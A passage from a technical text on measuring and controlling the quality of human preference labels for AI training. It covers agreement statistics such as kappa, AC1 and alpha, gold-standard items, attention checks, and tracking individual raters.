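Kappa and AC1 also diverge in real datasets. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on the better answer 72.1 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.421. On a yes-or-no question about completeness, raters answered yes only 11.8 per cent of the time. Kappa was almost the same, at 0.411, but AC1 was 0.846. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 episodes of an AI agent at work. On one question they agreed 74.2 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.306 and an AC1 of 0.595. Before the study began, the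 researchers had decided to report both coefficients, which prevents a team from choosing the more flattering one afterwards.

Verbal grades for these numbers don't help much. In the best-known scheme, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch, who devised the scheme for kappa, admitted its boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. It is more useful to publish how often each combination of labels occurred (both "harmless", both "harmful", and each kind of split), so that readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1 themselves.

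### Why random order protects comparisons

Randomly choosing which answer is called A and which B mostly prevents imbalanced labels from lowering kappa. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, but with random naming they would still choose A in about half of the comparisons. $P_e$ then stays near 0.5, and kappa is $2P_o - 1$. If the same choices are recorded as "InstructGPT" or "GPT-3", the imbalance raises $P_e$ to $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and two raters who agreed 72 per cent of the time would have a kappa below zero. This second kappa is also valid, but it is a harder test because it measures whether raters agree on individual answers more than they would just from knowing which model is usually better.

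A mild preference for one position hardly affects the statistic. If both raters chose A 60 per cent of the time, $P_e$ would be 0.52 instead of 0.50. It is still better to shuffle the order on screen separately for each rater, because two people who always click on the left would agree every time if they saw the same order, but only half the time if each saw their own.

A harm label applies to a single answer, so shuffling the order of answers cannot balance the labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compared language models as judges, mentions settings in which nearly every label for refusal was "no". It therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Anthropic avoided this imbalance in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by having raters choose the more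 harmful of two answers, but such a label doesn't show whether either answer was harmful.

### Many raters, missing labels and graded answers

Cohen's kappa is for two particular people who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters, provided that every item gets the same number of labels. Few preference projects meet that condition, because raters skip items and see different batches. Krippendorff's alpha copes with such gaps:

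$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the dataset regardless of item. For labels with no order, each mismatch counts as 1. With two raters and no missing labels, alpha is close to kappa, so it is just as sensitive to one label being much more common than the others.

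Agreement measures for graded preferences should give partial credit for near misses, because "slightly better" is closer to "better" than to "much worse". Weighted kappa does this for two raters, while alpha and AC2, the graded version of AC1, do it for larger groups. The usual method measures disagreement as the squared distance between two labels. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), labels of −3 and 3 give a disagreement of 36, while labels of 2 and 3 give a disagreement of 1.

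Squared distance gives a disagreement of 4 both to two raters who choose 1 and 3 and to two who choose −1 and 1, although the first pair prefer the same answer and the second pair prefer opposite answers. Most developers discard the strength of a preference before training, so only the second disagreement affects the reward model. A project with graded labels should therefore also report how often raters favoured the same answer.

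Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used weighted Cohen's kappa for *HelpSteer2*, a dataset with about 1,000 raters, because with so many people, several raters seldom labelled the same set of items. That is a slightly odd reason to avoid Krippendorff's alpha, which handles sparse overlap well, whereas Cohen's kappa assumes two raters with stable habits.

All of these figures describe single labels. Averages are more reliable because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.571 for one rater's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, but the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802. A paper that reports only the reliability of averages can look much better than one that reports only single-rater reliability, even if their raters are equally good.

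### How high agreement can go

The agreement rate of 52 per cent for the goldfish poems came from a 60–40 split. For any share $p$ who prefer answer A, the chance that two careful people both choose A or both choose B is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is a ceiling on raw agreement, because it assumes that nobody makes mistakes. It is 58 per cent when 70 in 100 people prefer A, 68 per cent for 80 in 100 and 82 per cent for 90 in 100. Solving for $p$ gives

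$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

where $a$ is raw agreement. An agreement rate of 72 per cent corresponds to $p = 0.83$, so raters who never made a mistake would agree no more often than OpenAI's did if 17 per cent of people honestly preferred the other answer.

Some of OpenAI's disagreements may have been mistakes. If 90 per cent of careful raters preferred response A, and each rater guessed on 17 per cent of the items, raw agreement would also be 72 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from differences of opinion.

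The ceiling on agreement makes fixed pass marks hard to defend. On evenly split comparisons, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90 per cent raw agreement, which means about 95 per cent of people must have the same preference on each item. A team that insisted on that kappa would have to throw out most questions of taste. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to judge a project against a replication of the same task instead of a universal cut-off.

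The 72 per cent could also be an average over very different items. If everyone agreed on 44 per cent of comparisons and the rest were toss-ups, raw agreement would be $0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72$. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater's label 83 per cent of the time if every item split 83 to 17, but 72 per cent of the time in the mixed case. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and its reward models predicted their choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy. Those models may have been close to the best possible accuracy or around ten points below it. James, citing Richie and colleagues, advises against treating agreement between raters as a hard limit on a model's performance, and this arithmetic supports that advice.

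### Agreement by difficulty

Reporting agreement separately for easy and hard comparisons helps to show whether a change in the overall rate comes from the raters' judgment or from the mix of comparisons. In OpenAI's 2020 project, researchers agreed about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80 per cent when one was the human-written reference. At those rates, a batch with equal numbers of each would average 72.5 per cent. If four fifths of the batch were the harder same-policy pairs, the average would be 68 per cent with no change in anyone's judgment.

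Comparisons tend to get harder as a project goes on, because a better policy produces fewer obviously bad answers. In its 2022 project, Anthropic found that its reward model became less accurate when both answers scored highly. Anthropic suggested that more sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart, although a shortage of such answers in the training data was another possible cause. A manager who sees only average agreement falling might blame the raters when the comparisons have become harder.

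Difficulty has to be measured by something other than rater disagreement, such as which models wrote the two answers or how far apart a reward model scores them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. Weighted kappa was 0.43, and it rose to 0.72 when the researchers dropped the pairs on which the two students' judgments were furthest apart. Removing disagreements raises agreement in any dataset, so the increase is weak evidence for their conclusion that the filtered dataset was of high quality.

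### How the question and the interface change agreement

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. When raters gave one overall preference, agreement was 61.7 per cent, probably because each rater had to decide how much weight to give safety, and people decide differently. Asking about the two criteria separately leaves that decision to the developer, who sets the balance during training.

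Many researchers believe that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10 and found it hard to judge how well raters were doing. Two good raters might rank answers identically but use different parts of the scale, with one giving 6 and 8 where the other gave 3 and 5. Scores also tended to bunch around a few values, such as 7 and 8, so raters could get past the quality checks with simple strategies.

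Scores also lose some distinctions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters gave both scores and preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference in agreement between direct preferences and preferences derived from scores. Their students compared answers directly and, on a separate occasion, scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then treated the answer each student had scored higher as the preferred one. Two students agreed on 59 per cent of the direct preferences (weighted kappa 0.40) and 54 per cent of the derived ones (0.38). The instructions were deliberately vague, so a clear rubric might have widened or closed the gap.

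The most disputed items did change with the format. The overlap between them was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items and chance alone would give 0.1 or a little more. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two people with no real preference will often agree by luck, which can make a truly ambiguous item appear clear in one format. However, the same student favoured the same answer in both formats only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as two different students agreed in one format, so the format evidently affected the choices themselves.

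A better-designed labelling tool does not guarantee better agreement. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, interviewed six experienced in-house raters about their existing tool and built a new one that was easier to read and highlighted matching words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 with the old tool to 0.46 with the new one. All six raters said the highlighting was useful, although one of them never used it.

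The new interface also gave raters a harder task. In the old one they picked the best of five summaries, while in the new one they ranked as many of the best ones as they liked. They had also used the old interface for six months, and kappa in the new one had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 items. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the interface itself helped or hurt agreement. Agreement was also related to how often raters changed their top choice before submitting, so a log of those changes could help identify hard items before a second rater labels them.

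### Published agreement rates

Two further studies compared existing preference labels with new ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used items from Anthropic's dialogue data. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three people relabel 500 pairs of generated music clips. The table lists their results with the others. Percentages are raw agreement, and chance agreement is about 50 per cent unless the table gives another figure.

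| Data | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four (chance 25%) | Two raters | 38% on sentiment, 46% on Reddit summaries |
| | Author and rater | 44% and 38% |
| | Two authors | 62% and 61% |
| OpenAI's 2020 summaries | Rater and researcher | 77% |
| | Two researchers, working alone | 73% |
| | Two researchers, after discussion | About 95% |
| | Two raters, across the training data | 72% |
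| InstructGPT | Two screened raters | 72.6% |
| | Two unscreened raters | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's 2022 dialogues | Researcher and rater | About 63% |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think*, same dialogues | New and original labels | 59% |
| | New raters with each other | Alpha 0.25 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, same dialogues, ties allowed (chance about 36%) | Two students | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two raters, separate questions | 69.0% on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety |
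| | Two raters, one overall question | 61.7% |
| Gooding and colleagues, best of five | Two raters, old interface | Kappa 0.59 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores | Raters, before and after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.465 and 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Raters, before and after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.489 and 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Raters, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
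| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Two raters | 72.1%, Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| Ma and colleagues, music | New and original labels | 75.2% on musicality, 75.0% on fit to the prompt |

The HelpSteer figures are easy to misread because some were calculated after removing labels that disagreed. HelpSteer2-Preference used three to five raters per comparison, and their raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even these three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons with an overall tie raised it to 0.878. Keeping only the most similar labels inevitably raises kappa somewhat. If five people each flip a coin, at least three will get the same result, so keeping the three most similar flips always produces perfect agreement.

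The filtered figure measures how consistent the remaining labels are. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 72 per cent, which includes disagreements that NVIDIA's filter would have removed. For HelpSteer2, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all labels at various stages. Part of the rise in its kappa came from clearer guidelines on edge cases, and the published figures don't separate this effect from that of the filtering.

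Even two filtered figures may not be comparable. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper lists its own 0.890 next to 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but only the 0.878 excludes tied comparisons. The fairer comparison is probably with 0.843, the earlier dataset's figure with ties included.

The two 59 per cent results on Anthropic's dialogues are not equivalent either, because Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose "no preference", which gave them more ways to disagree. When the researchers counted "no preference" as compatible with any choice, agreement on the same labels rose to 81 per cent.

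Agreement rates are safer to compare within one project. OpenAI measured its 2020 figures of 77 and 73 per cent on the same kind of summaries, and the difference between them is within the margins of error (two and four points). Small samples give much less precise results. With 100 shared items, a result of 72 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about nine points either way. Reducing that to three points takes about 1,000 items.

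### When raters agree for the wrong reasons

Agreement statistics measure only how far raters' labels match, and a shared shortcut can produce high agreement as easily as shared good judgment can. For example, two raters who always chose the longer answer would agree every time without reading either answer.

The 2019 figures offer slight evidence of this. When judging sentiment, raters matched the authors 44 per cent of the time and each other 38 per cent. With Reddit summaries, they matched the authors 38 per cent of the time and each other 46 per cent. One would expect this lower agreement with the authors on summaries if many raters were checking for copied sentences and the authors weren't, but the gap is small enough to be chance, given a margin of five points on the authors' figure. The gap is also easy to miss because the paper's main text presents 38 and 46 per cent as agreement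 between authors and raters, while the full breakdown in its appendix gives them as agreement between raters.

In 2022, Anthropic's raters often preferred answers that contained web links, including links that did not work. Anthropic had not expected the raters to check facts in any depth. A second rater who also didn't click the links would have agreed with the first.

Adding more raters from the same pool does not help expose a shared shortcut, such as preferring longer answers, because the new raters are likely to take it too. Comparing raters' labels with those of people who have more time or better tools helps more, as does including pairs in which the shortcut leads to the worse answer. For example, pairing a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one will expose a preference for length, but only if someone has already established which answer is correct.

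## Gold-standard items: making, hiding and scoring them

Gold-standard items are tasks with an answer settled in advance, such as choosing between a short, correct response and a long, wrong one. Projects mix them into ordinary work, check how often each rater picks the settled answer, and warn, retrain or remove raters who miss too many. Crowdsourcing companies used this check for questions with clear answers, such as whether a search result matches a query. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists it among the usual checks on preference labels, but points out that preferences often have no correct answer.

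### Choosing items and settling their answers

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) summarises what crowdsourcing projects want from gold items. Each item should have an unambiguous answer and look like the rest of the work. No option should be right much more often than the others, and a rater should rarely see the same item twice. Projects also want few gold items, because experts usually have to supply the answers and projects pay raters for labels that add no new data. Keeping the set small conflicts with avoiding repeats, because raters soon start to see the same items again.

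Oleson and colleagues showed in 2011 that a project could use a larger share of gold at no extra cost by generating it with a program, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues. For preference labels, a program might change a date or delete a step in a sound answer, so that the altered copy is clearly worse than the original. Such items would test only the kinds of error someone thought to program.

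Gold items can also come from agreement between raters. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small handmade set and enlarging it by pooling several raters' answers to new items. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) describes an early use of this idea in a comparison task. Many of the first responses looked random, and most of the bad ones came from a few people. The researchers then made a fifth of each batch gold, using comparisons on which earlier raters had agreed overwhelmingly, and cheating fell sharply. They also limited how much one person could do in a day and admitted only raters with good records, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gold.

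A few raters can agree by chance on an item that has no right answer. Three raters choosing at random between two answers will all pick the same one 25 per cent of the time. Suppose half of the candidate items are toss-ups with no right answer, and 95 per cent of careful people would choose the same answer on the other half. If a project kept every item on which three raters agreed, it would keep 25 per cent of the toss-ups and 86 per cent of the clear items, so about 23 per cent of its gold-standard items would have no right answer. Requiring five raters to agree would reduce that share to 7 per cent, and requiring seven would reduce it to 2 per cent.

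### How the answer key trains raters

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) showed that raters learn from how often each answer is correct, as well as from the items themselves. The raters sorted an online retailer's search results into matching, not matching, off topic and spam. About 83 per cent of the results were "not matching".

Le and colleagues randomly assigned 255 raters to five versions of a task that differed only in their gold items. "Not matching" was the right answer to 8 per cent of the gold items in one version, 47 per cent in the middle version and 84 per cent in the version most skewed towards that answer. Raters first had to pass a training round of 20 items. They then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones, and were given the right answer and the reason for it whenever they got a gold item wrong. Raters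 with poor accuracy were warned and then blocked.

Individual raters were most accurate, at 79 per cent, when the gold was as lopsided as the real data, and scored 69 per cent when "not matching" was rarest in the gold. Clicking "not matching" every time would have scored 83 per cent, which is higher than either. Majority votes were most accurate with the most evenly balanced gold, at 87.7 per cent, against 85 per cent with the gold that matched the real data. This is probably because lopsided gold taught raters to lean towards the same label, so they made the same errors, which voting could not remove. Only 17 to 37 raters passed the training round in each version, so some of the difference may come from who happened to be in each group.

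Randomizing the order of answers in preference items stops position from revealing the correct one, but other patterns can remain. If the longer answer is correct in 80 per cent of gold items, raters who receive feedback will soon notice. A project should therefore also balance its gold items by length, formatting and whether the correct answer refuses the request.

### Scale AI's benchmark items in 2019

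For OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale AI had to adapt this method to a task without an answer key. Ziegler and colleagues supplied about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. The benchmark items were comparisons of the untrained model's outputs on which several of Scale's trusted raters had agreed. Raters chose among four answers, which made chance agreement less likely than it would be with two. Three people choosing at random all agree one time in 16 with four answers, compared with one time in four with two.

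Scale then mixed these benchmark items in with the real ones given to freelance raters. It estimated each freelancer's performance on the benchmarks and adjusted how often they saw one, based partly on how confident it was that they could label that kind of item correctly. Freelancers who did badly lost access to the work. Scale also sometimes compared labels with a small set of answers from the OpenAI researchers.

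Ziegler and colleagues give no formula, but Bayes' rule shows why it helps to vary how often a rater gets benchmark items. Suppose a rater is either good, and gets 95 per cent of benchmark items right, or poor, and gets 70 per cent right. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the rater is good by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. Ten right answers raise the odds 21-fold, after which the rater needs little checking. One mistake cancels about six right answers, so it makes sense to send that rater more benchmark items straight away.

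This checking took many labels. OpenAI did not train on the benchmark labels and reported only the labels it used, so raters did more work than the published totals suggest. For a short project, finding good raters can easily take more labels than training the model, although a vendor can spread that work over several projects. A project that collects labels in batches can score all the gold items in a batch before training on any of that batch. OpenAI could not do this when it trained its model as the labels arrived.

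### Silent gold, feedback and attention checks

Gold items are silent when raters do not learn which items were gold or how they did on them. This is the default in Potato, an open-source labelling tool, according to its *Quality Control Features* documentation. Only managers see each rater's accuracy on the gold items. With feedback switched on, raters learn immediately whether they chose correctly, and the project can also show them the correct answer and an explanation.

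An instructed attention check is a cruder test in which the item itself contains the answer, for example by telling the rater to select "positive". Potato handles these checks separately from gold items. One sample configuration inserts an attention check every 10 items, warns the rater after two failures and blocks them after five. It also counts any answer given in under three seconds as a failure.

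The best evidence for feedback comes from a task in which raters drew boxes around faces in photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five common ways of improving this work on Mechanical Turk, and only gold items with feedback raised quality. Higher pay for crowded photographs, bonuses, smaller subtasks and having raters improve earlier raters' boxes did not. In the most successful version, raters took tests at the start and throughout, with warnings and bonuses tied to their results, and their boxes were 7.5 per cent more accurate than those of raters who got no feedback.

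Whether a box fits a face is a matter of fact, so the feedback raters received was factual. Feedback on preferences often reflects the project's priorities, in which case gold items with feedback continue to calibrate raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite evidence that feedback can bias raters towards the particular examples a project has chosen.

Feedback on a gold item makes it unusable for measurement, because the rater then knows it is gold and can tell other people. A project that wants both to teach and to measure raters therefore needs two sets of gold items, and should give no feedback on the set used for measurement.

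An attention check tests only whether the rater read one sentence. A rater could pass by scanning each prompt for instructions and clicking at random on everything else. The check also does little to stop raters from handing their work to a chatbot. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a finding by Westwood that language models pass nearly all attention checks in survey experiments. Even so, in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect written text from crowds, 61 per cent named attention checks as a defence against AI-written responses.

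### Letting a reward model choose the gold

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, start from a simple model of rater behaviour. A rater judges a share $\theta$ of items with care and guesses on the others. This share is the rater's commitment rate. If a share $p$ of careful people would choose the settled answer to a gold item, the rater chooses it with probability

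$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When careful raters would split evenly on an item, $p$ is 0.5 and $\theta$ drops out of the formula, so a careful rater and a coin-flipper do equally well. If all careful raters would choose the same answer, a rater with a commitment rate of 0.9 is right 95 per cent of the time and one with a rate of 0.4 is right 70 per cent of the time. If only 80 per cent of careful raters would choose it, the figures are 77 and 62 per cent. Measuring this smaller difference with the same relative precision takes between four and five times as many items.

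Gold should therefore have answers that are as certain as possible. Liu and colleagues add that it should look like ordinary work, since otherwise raters may treat it differently. Their selection method tries to meet both conditions:

1. Score both answers in every unlabelled comparison with an existing reward model.
2. Convert the difference between the two scores into a probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the first answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
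3. Calculate the certainty, $c = 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$, which runs from 0 for a toss-up to 1.
4. Use the comparisons with the highest certainty as gold.

The goldfish poems had a score difference of 0.8, so $\hat p$ is 0.69 and the certainty is only 0.38. A pair with a difference of 5 would have a certainty of 0.99 and be a good candidate. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred items, and suggest that human experts check the model's candidates.

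To test the idea, they ran a reward model on six sets of existing preference labels. In most sets, its choices matched more than 90 per cent of the labels in the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. But the labels in one set, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, and in another they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which made the right choice clearer. Accuracy just above 90 per cent would also leave nearly one in ten gold items with a wrong answer, so the expert check is worth doing.

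### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues then compared their gold with instructed attention checks on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit people for studies. Each of 90 raters saw nine prompts, most of them dubious requests such as how to avoid paying for copyrighted material, and picked the safer of two answers. Two of the nine were test items. For half the raters, these were gold items, the two pairs on which the reward model was most certain. The other half saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which answer to select. All the raters knew that a bonus depended on an attention check that resembled the other questions.

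| Test items | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed | Raters who missed at least one test item | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold items separated the stronger raters from the weaker ones by a wider margin. This is plausible because a real gold item requires the same judgment as the rest of the work. But the evidence is weak, since each rater saw only two test items and seven others. If errors were independent, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of at least five points, however many raters passed, and the observed difference is about four points.

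Some instructed items also contradicted the task. In one, a person asked how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad. The added sentence told raters to select the answer that explained how, although the general instruction was to choose the safer answer. A rater who followed the general instruction would have counted as inattentive, which could have narrowed the gap for instructed checks.

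The experiment also had no group without test items, so it cannot show that gold made anyone work better. Liu and colleagues suggest that real gold influences raters' behaviour more strongly, but careful people tend to do well on everything, which would produce a gap between those who pass and those who fail even if the test changed nobody's behaviour. The researchers had also chosen the other seven pairs because a reward model favoured the labelled answer with at least 90 per cent confidence, so the results provide little evidence about close comparisons.

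### What a pass mark can detect

A rater's score on gold is partly luck. If a rater has probability $a$ of getting each item right, and the pass mark is 17 out of 20, the probability of passing is

$$\sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k} a^k (1-a)^{20-k}$$

A rater who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of passing the test, compared with 11 per cent for a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time. The table also shows the chance of passing ten such tests in a row, as a rater might have to do over a long project.

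| Rater's accuracy on gold | Passes one test | Passes ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 85% |
| 90% | 87% | 24% |
| 85% | 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 41% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | Under 1% |

A single 20-item test separates very good raters from very poor ones, but it is unreliable for those in between. Shorter tests are less reliable still. If the pass mark is 4 out of 5, a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of passing. A crowdsourcing platform that Checco and colleagues studied started raters with a quiz of ten gold items and by default required 70 per cent accuracy. Someone guessing at random between two answers would pass such a quiz 17 per cent of the time.

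Removing raters after a single failure is also a mistake, because over ten tests a project would lose 15 per cent of its best raters. It would do better to add up each rater's results over time, or to give a second test to anyone who fails the first.

How likely a failed rater is to be poor also depends on how many poor raters are left in the pool. Suppose 10 of 100 raters are right 70 per cent of the time and the other 90 are right 95 per cent of the time. About nine of the poor raters and one or two of the good ones would fail the test. If an earlier screening had left only two poor raters, about two poor raters and one or two good ones would fail, so nearly half of those who failed would be good. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took an entry test, and 145 passed and did some of the work. The researchers then blocked only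 one of them based on the hidden gold items.

Errors in the answer key can do more damage than bad luck. If 2 of the 20 answers in the key are wrong, the rater who is right 95 per cent of the time passes only 79 per cent of the time. Managers should check which items raters missed before acting on the score. If many otherwise strong raters miss the same gold item, the key is probably wrong or the item has no right answer.

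Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who gives 400 labels would get 20 gold items, and one who gives 10,000 would get 100. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price, so it is only a starting point for preference labels.

### When raters recognise the gold

Gold items are meant to be hidden, but raters who compare notes can identify them because each one appears more often than an ordinary item. Suppose a project collects 100,000 labels and 5 per cent of them are for gold items, the share that *Reward Lightning* used. With 100 gold items, each is labelled about 50 times, while most ordinary comparisons may go to a single person. For this reason, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against putting only a few gold items into a large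 batch.

Checco and colleagues simulated such cooperation using logs from two real jobs, and assumed that every rater took part. In a job with 76,183 labels and 4.3 per cent gold, raters could have skipped about half of their work. Their accuracy on gold would have dropped by about 4 per cent but stayed above the pass mark of 70 per cent. In some versions of the other job, they could have skipped four fifths of their work. These are worst cases, because raters would identify less of the gold if only some of them cooperated.

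A larger set of gold makes this harder, but experts' time is expensive. In one example, raising the share of gold from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent would have added 54 per cent to the cost of the labels. Collecting more labels for each ordinary item helped little. Penalising fast work would also penalise honest people who are quick. Checco and colleagues favour keeping raters for longer, which slows the spread of information about gold and lets people improve with practice. Projects can also generate fresh gold with software, or stop picking items evenly at random from the whole set.

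The danger may be smaller in practice than in the simulation. In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini told real raters which items were likely to be gold. The raters spent longer on those items but did not neglect the others, and overall quality rose. However, people in a study may behave better than people trying to earn as much as possible per hour.

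Raters can identify gold items without comparing notes if those items look different from the rest. Scale's benchmark items in 2019 came from the untrained model. At first they were indistinguishable from the real comparisons, but during training the policy began to copy whole sentences from its sources, so its samples no longer resembled the benchmark items. An observant freelancer could have learned to recognise the benchmark items by their older style.

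The remedy is to make new gold items from each new policy's outputs and retire the old ones. This takes more work each round, because people have to decide the correct labels again and a better policy produces fewer pairs with an obvious winner. Pairing an answer from the current policy with a deliberately damaged copy avoids both problems, as long as the style doesn't make the damage obvious. Gold items that change with the policy can't also serve as anchor comparisons, which must stay fixed to reveal changes in raters' criteria.

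### What easy gold misses

Choosing gold items on which raters are unanimous or a reward model is confident selects for easy ones. Getting these right shows that a rater was paying attention, but reveals much less about how that person handles a close comparison. Suppose two raters both get 95 per cent of easy items right, but on hard items one chooses the better answer 75 per cent of the time and the other guesses. They would pass easy gold items equally often, but if 60 per cent of the real work is hard, 83 per cent of the first rater's labels would be right and only 68 per cent of the second's.

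*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* recommends that test items cover the range of questions in the task. For preference labels, this means including hard items with a defensible answer, such as a fluent explanation with one wrong step paired with a clumsy but correct one. Experts can settle these with enough time and the right tools, and they should record both the answer and the reason for it. If someone reads the reason and still disagrees, the item is probably unsuitable as gold.

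It also makes sense to score easy and hard gold items separately. A rater who misses several easy items probably isn't reading, while one who misses several hard items may need training or a different subject. A single pass mark hides this difference. If the share of hard items varies between batches, a rater can also fail just because one batch was harder.

### Whose answer counts as correct

When a reward model selects the gold items and its preferences serve as the correct answers, raters pass by agreeing with the model. If the model overrates long answers, some of the pairs it is most certain about will contain a padded answer that it wrongly prefers. Raters who reject the padded answer will fail those items, while raters who share the model's bias will pass and their labels will train the next reward model. A rater who secretly lets a chatbot choose might also pass, since language models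 and reward models probably share many preferences.

*Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a dataset of car advertisements, shows that checking raters against a model can be useful but risky. The researchers compared 44 rater accounts with a language model's labels and, where they could, with other raters' labels. They had planned to flag an account only if it did badly on both comparisons, but few raters had labelled the same items, so the rule flagged nobody. They then removed two accounts that had done badly against the model alone, after reading all 30 affected records and confirming that the raters had misread the task. In one case, a rater had linked the word "alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

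That is a sensible procedure for facts about cars. The researchers then replaced the 30 records with the model's own labels, which automatically helped to raise measured agreement between people and the model. With preference labels, the same step would overwrite the views of people who disagreed with the model. Potato avoids a related problem by not counting machine raters towards the agreement required to turn an item into gold automatically. Similar tools can make the same mistake and add it to the answer key before any person has looked at the item. Projects that use a reward model to find candidate gold items can similarly have several people decide the answers without seeing the model's choice.

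Selecting gold items by human agreement can still turn a majority view into a rule. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when AI systems should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which three people agreed. This excluded disputes such as whether unusual formatting makes a formal message more readable or is out of place. Such cases are rightly left out of the gold set, but scoring raters only on uncontested items doesn't show how they treat contested ones.

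A project can use contested items without marking any single choice as wrong. Suppose it has 50 comparisons on which careful people split 80 to 20. A typical careful rater would match the majority about 40 times and a guesser about 25 times, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than seven. Someone who strongly and consistently prefers the minority answers would match far fewer than 25, which is good evidence that they are reading the items. A careful rater with mixed tastes could still match about 25 and look like a guesser. Repeating items can help distinguish the two, since a guesser will often give a different answer the second time.

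Another option is to check that raters have read the text, without scoring their preferences. Checco and colleagues mention a proposal by Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) to add questions with checkable answers to subjective tasks, chosen so that answering them takes about as much effort as doing the whole task properly. For instance, before choosing between two summaries of the wedding post, a rater could be asked which one mentions the bridal party. A rater who answers correctly could still prefer either summary.

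## Tracking each rater: expert review, repeated items and behaviour

Gold-standard items reveal little about how a rater handles close comparisons. A manager can assess these by checking the rater's labels against an expert's or against the rater's own earlier labels for the same items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many items each method needs, using the same commitment-rate model, where $\theta$ is the share of items a rater judges with care instead of guessing.

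### Expert review

An expert labels a random sample of a rater's comparisons, and the manager counts how often the two labels match. When the rater guesses, they match half the time. When the rater is careful, the chance of a match depends on the comparison. If a share $p$ of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert chooses A with probability $p_e$, the chance is

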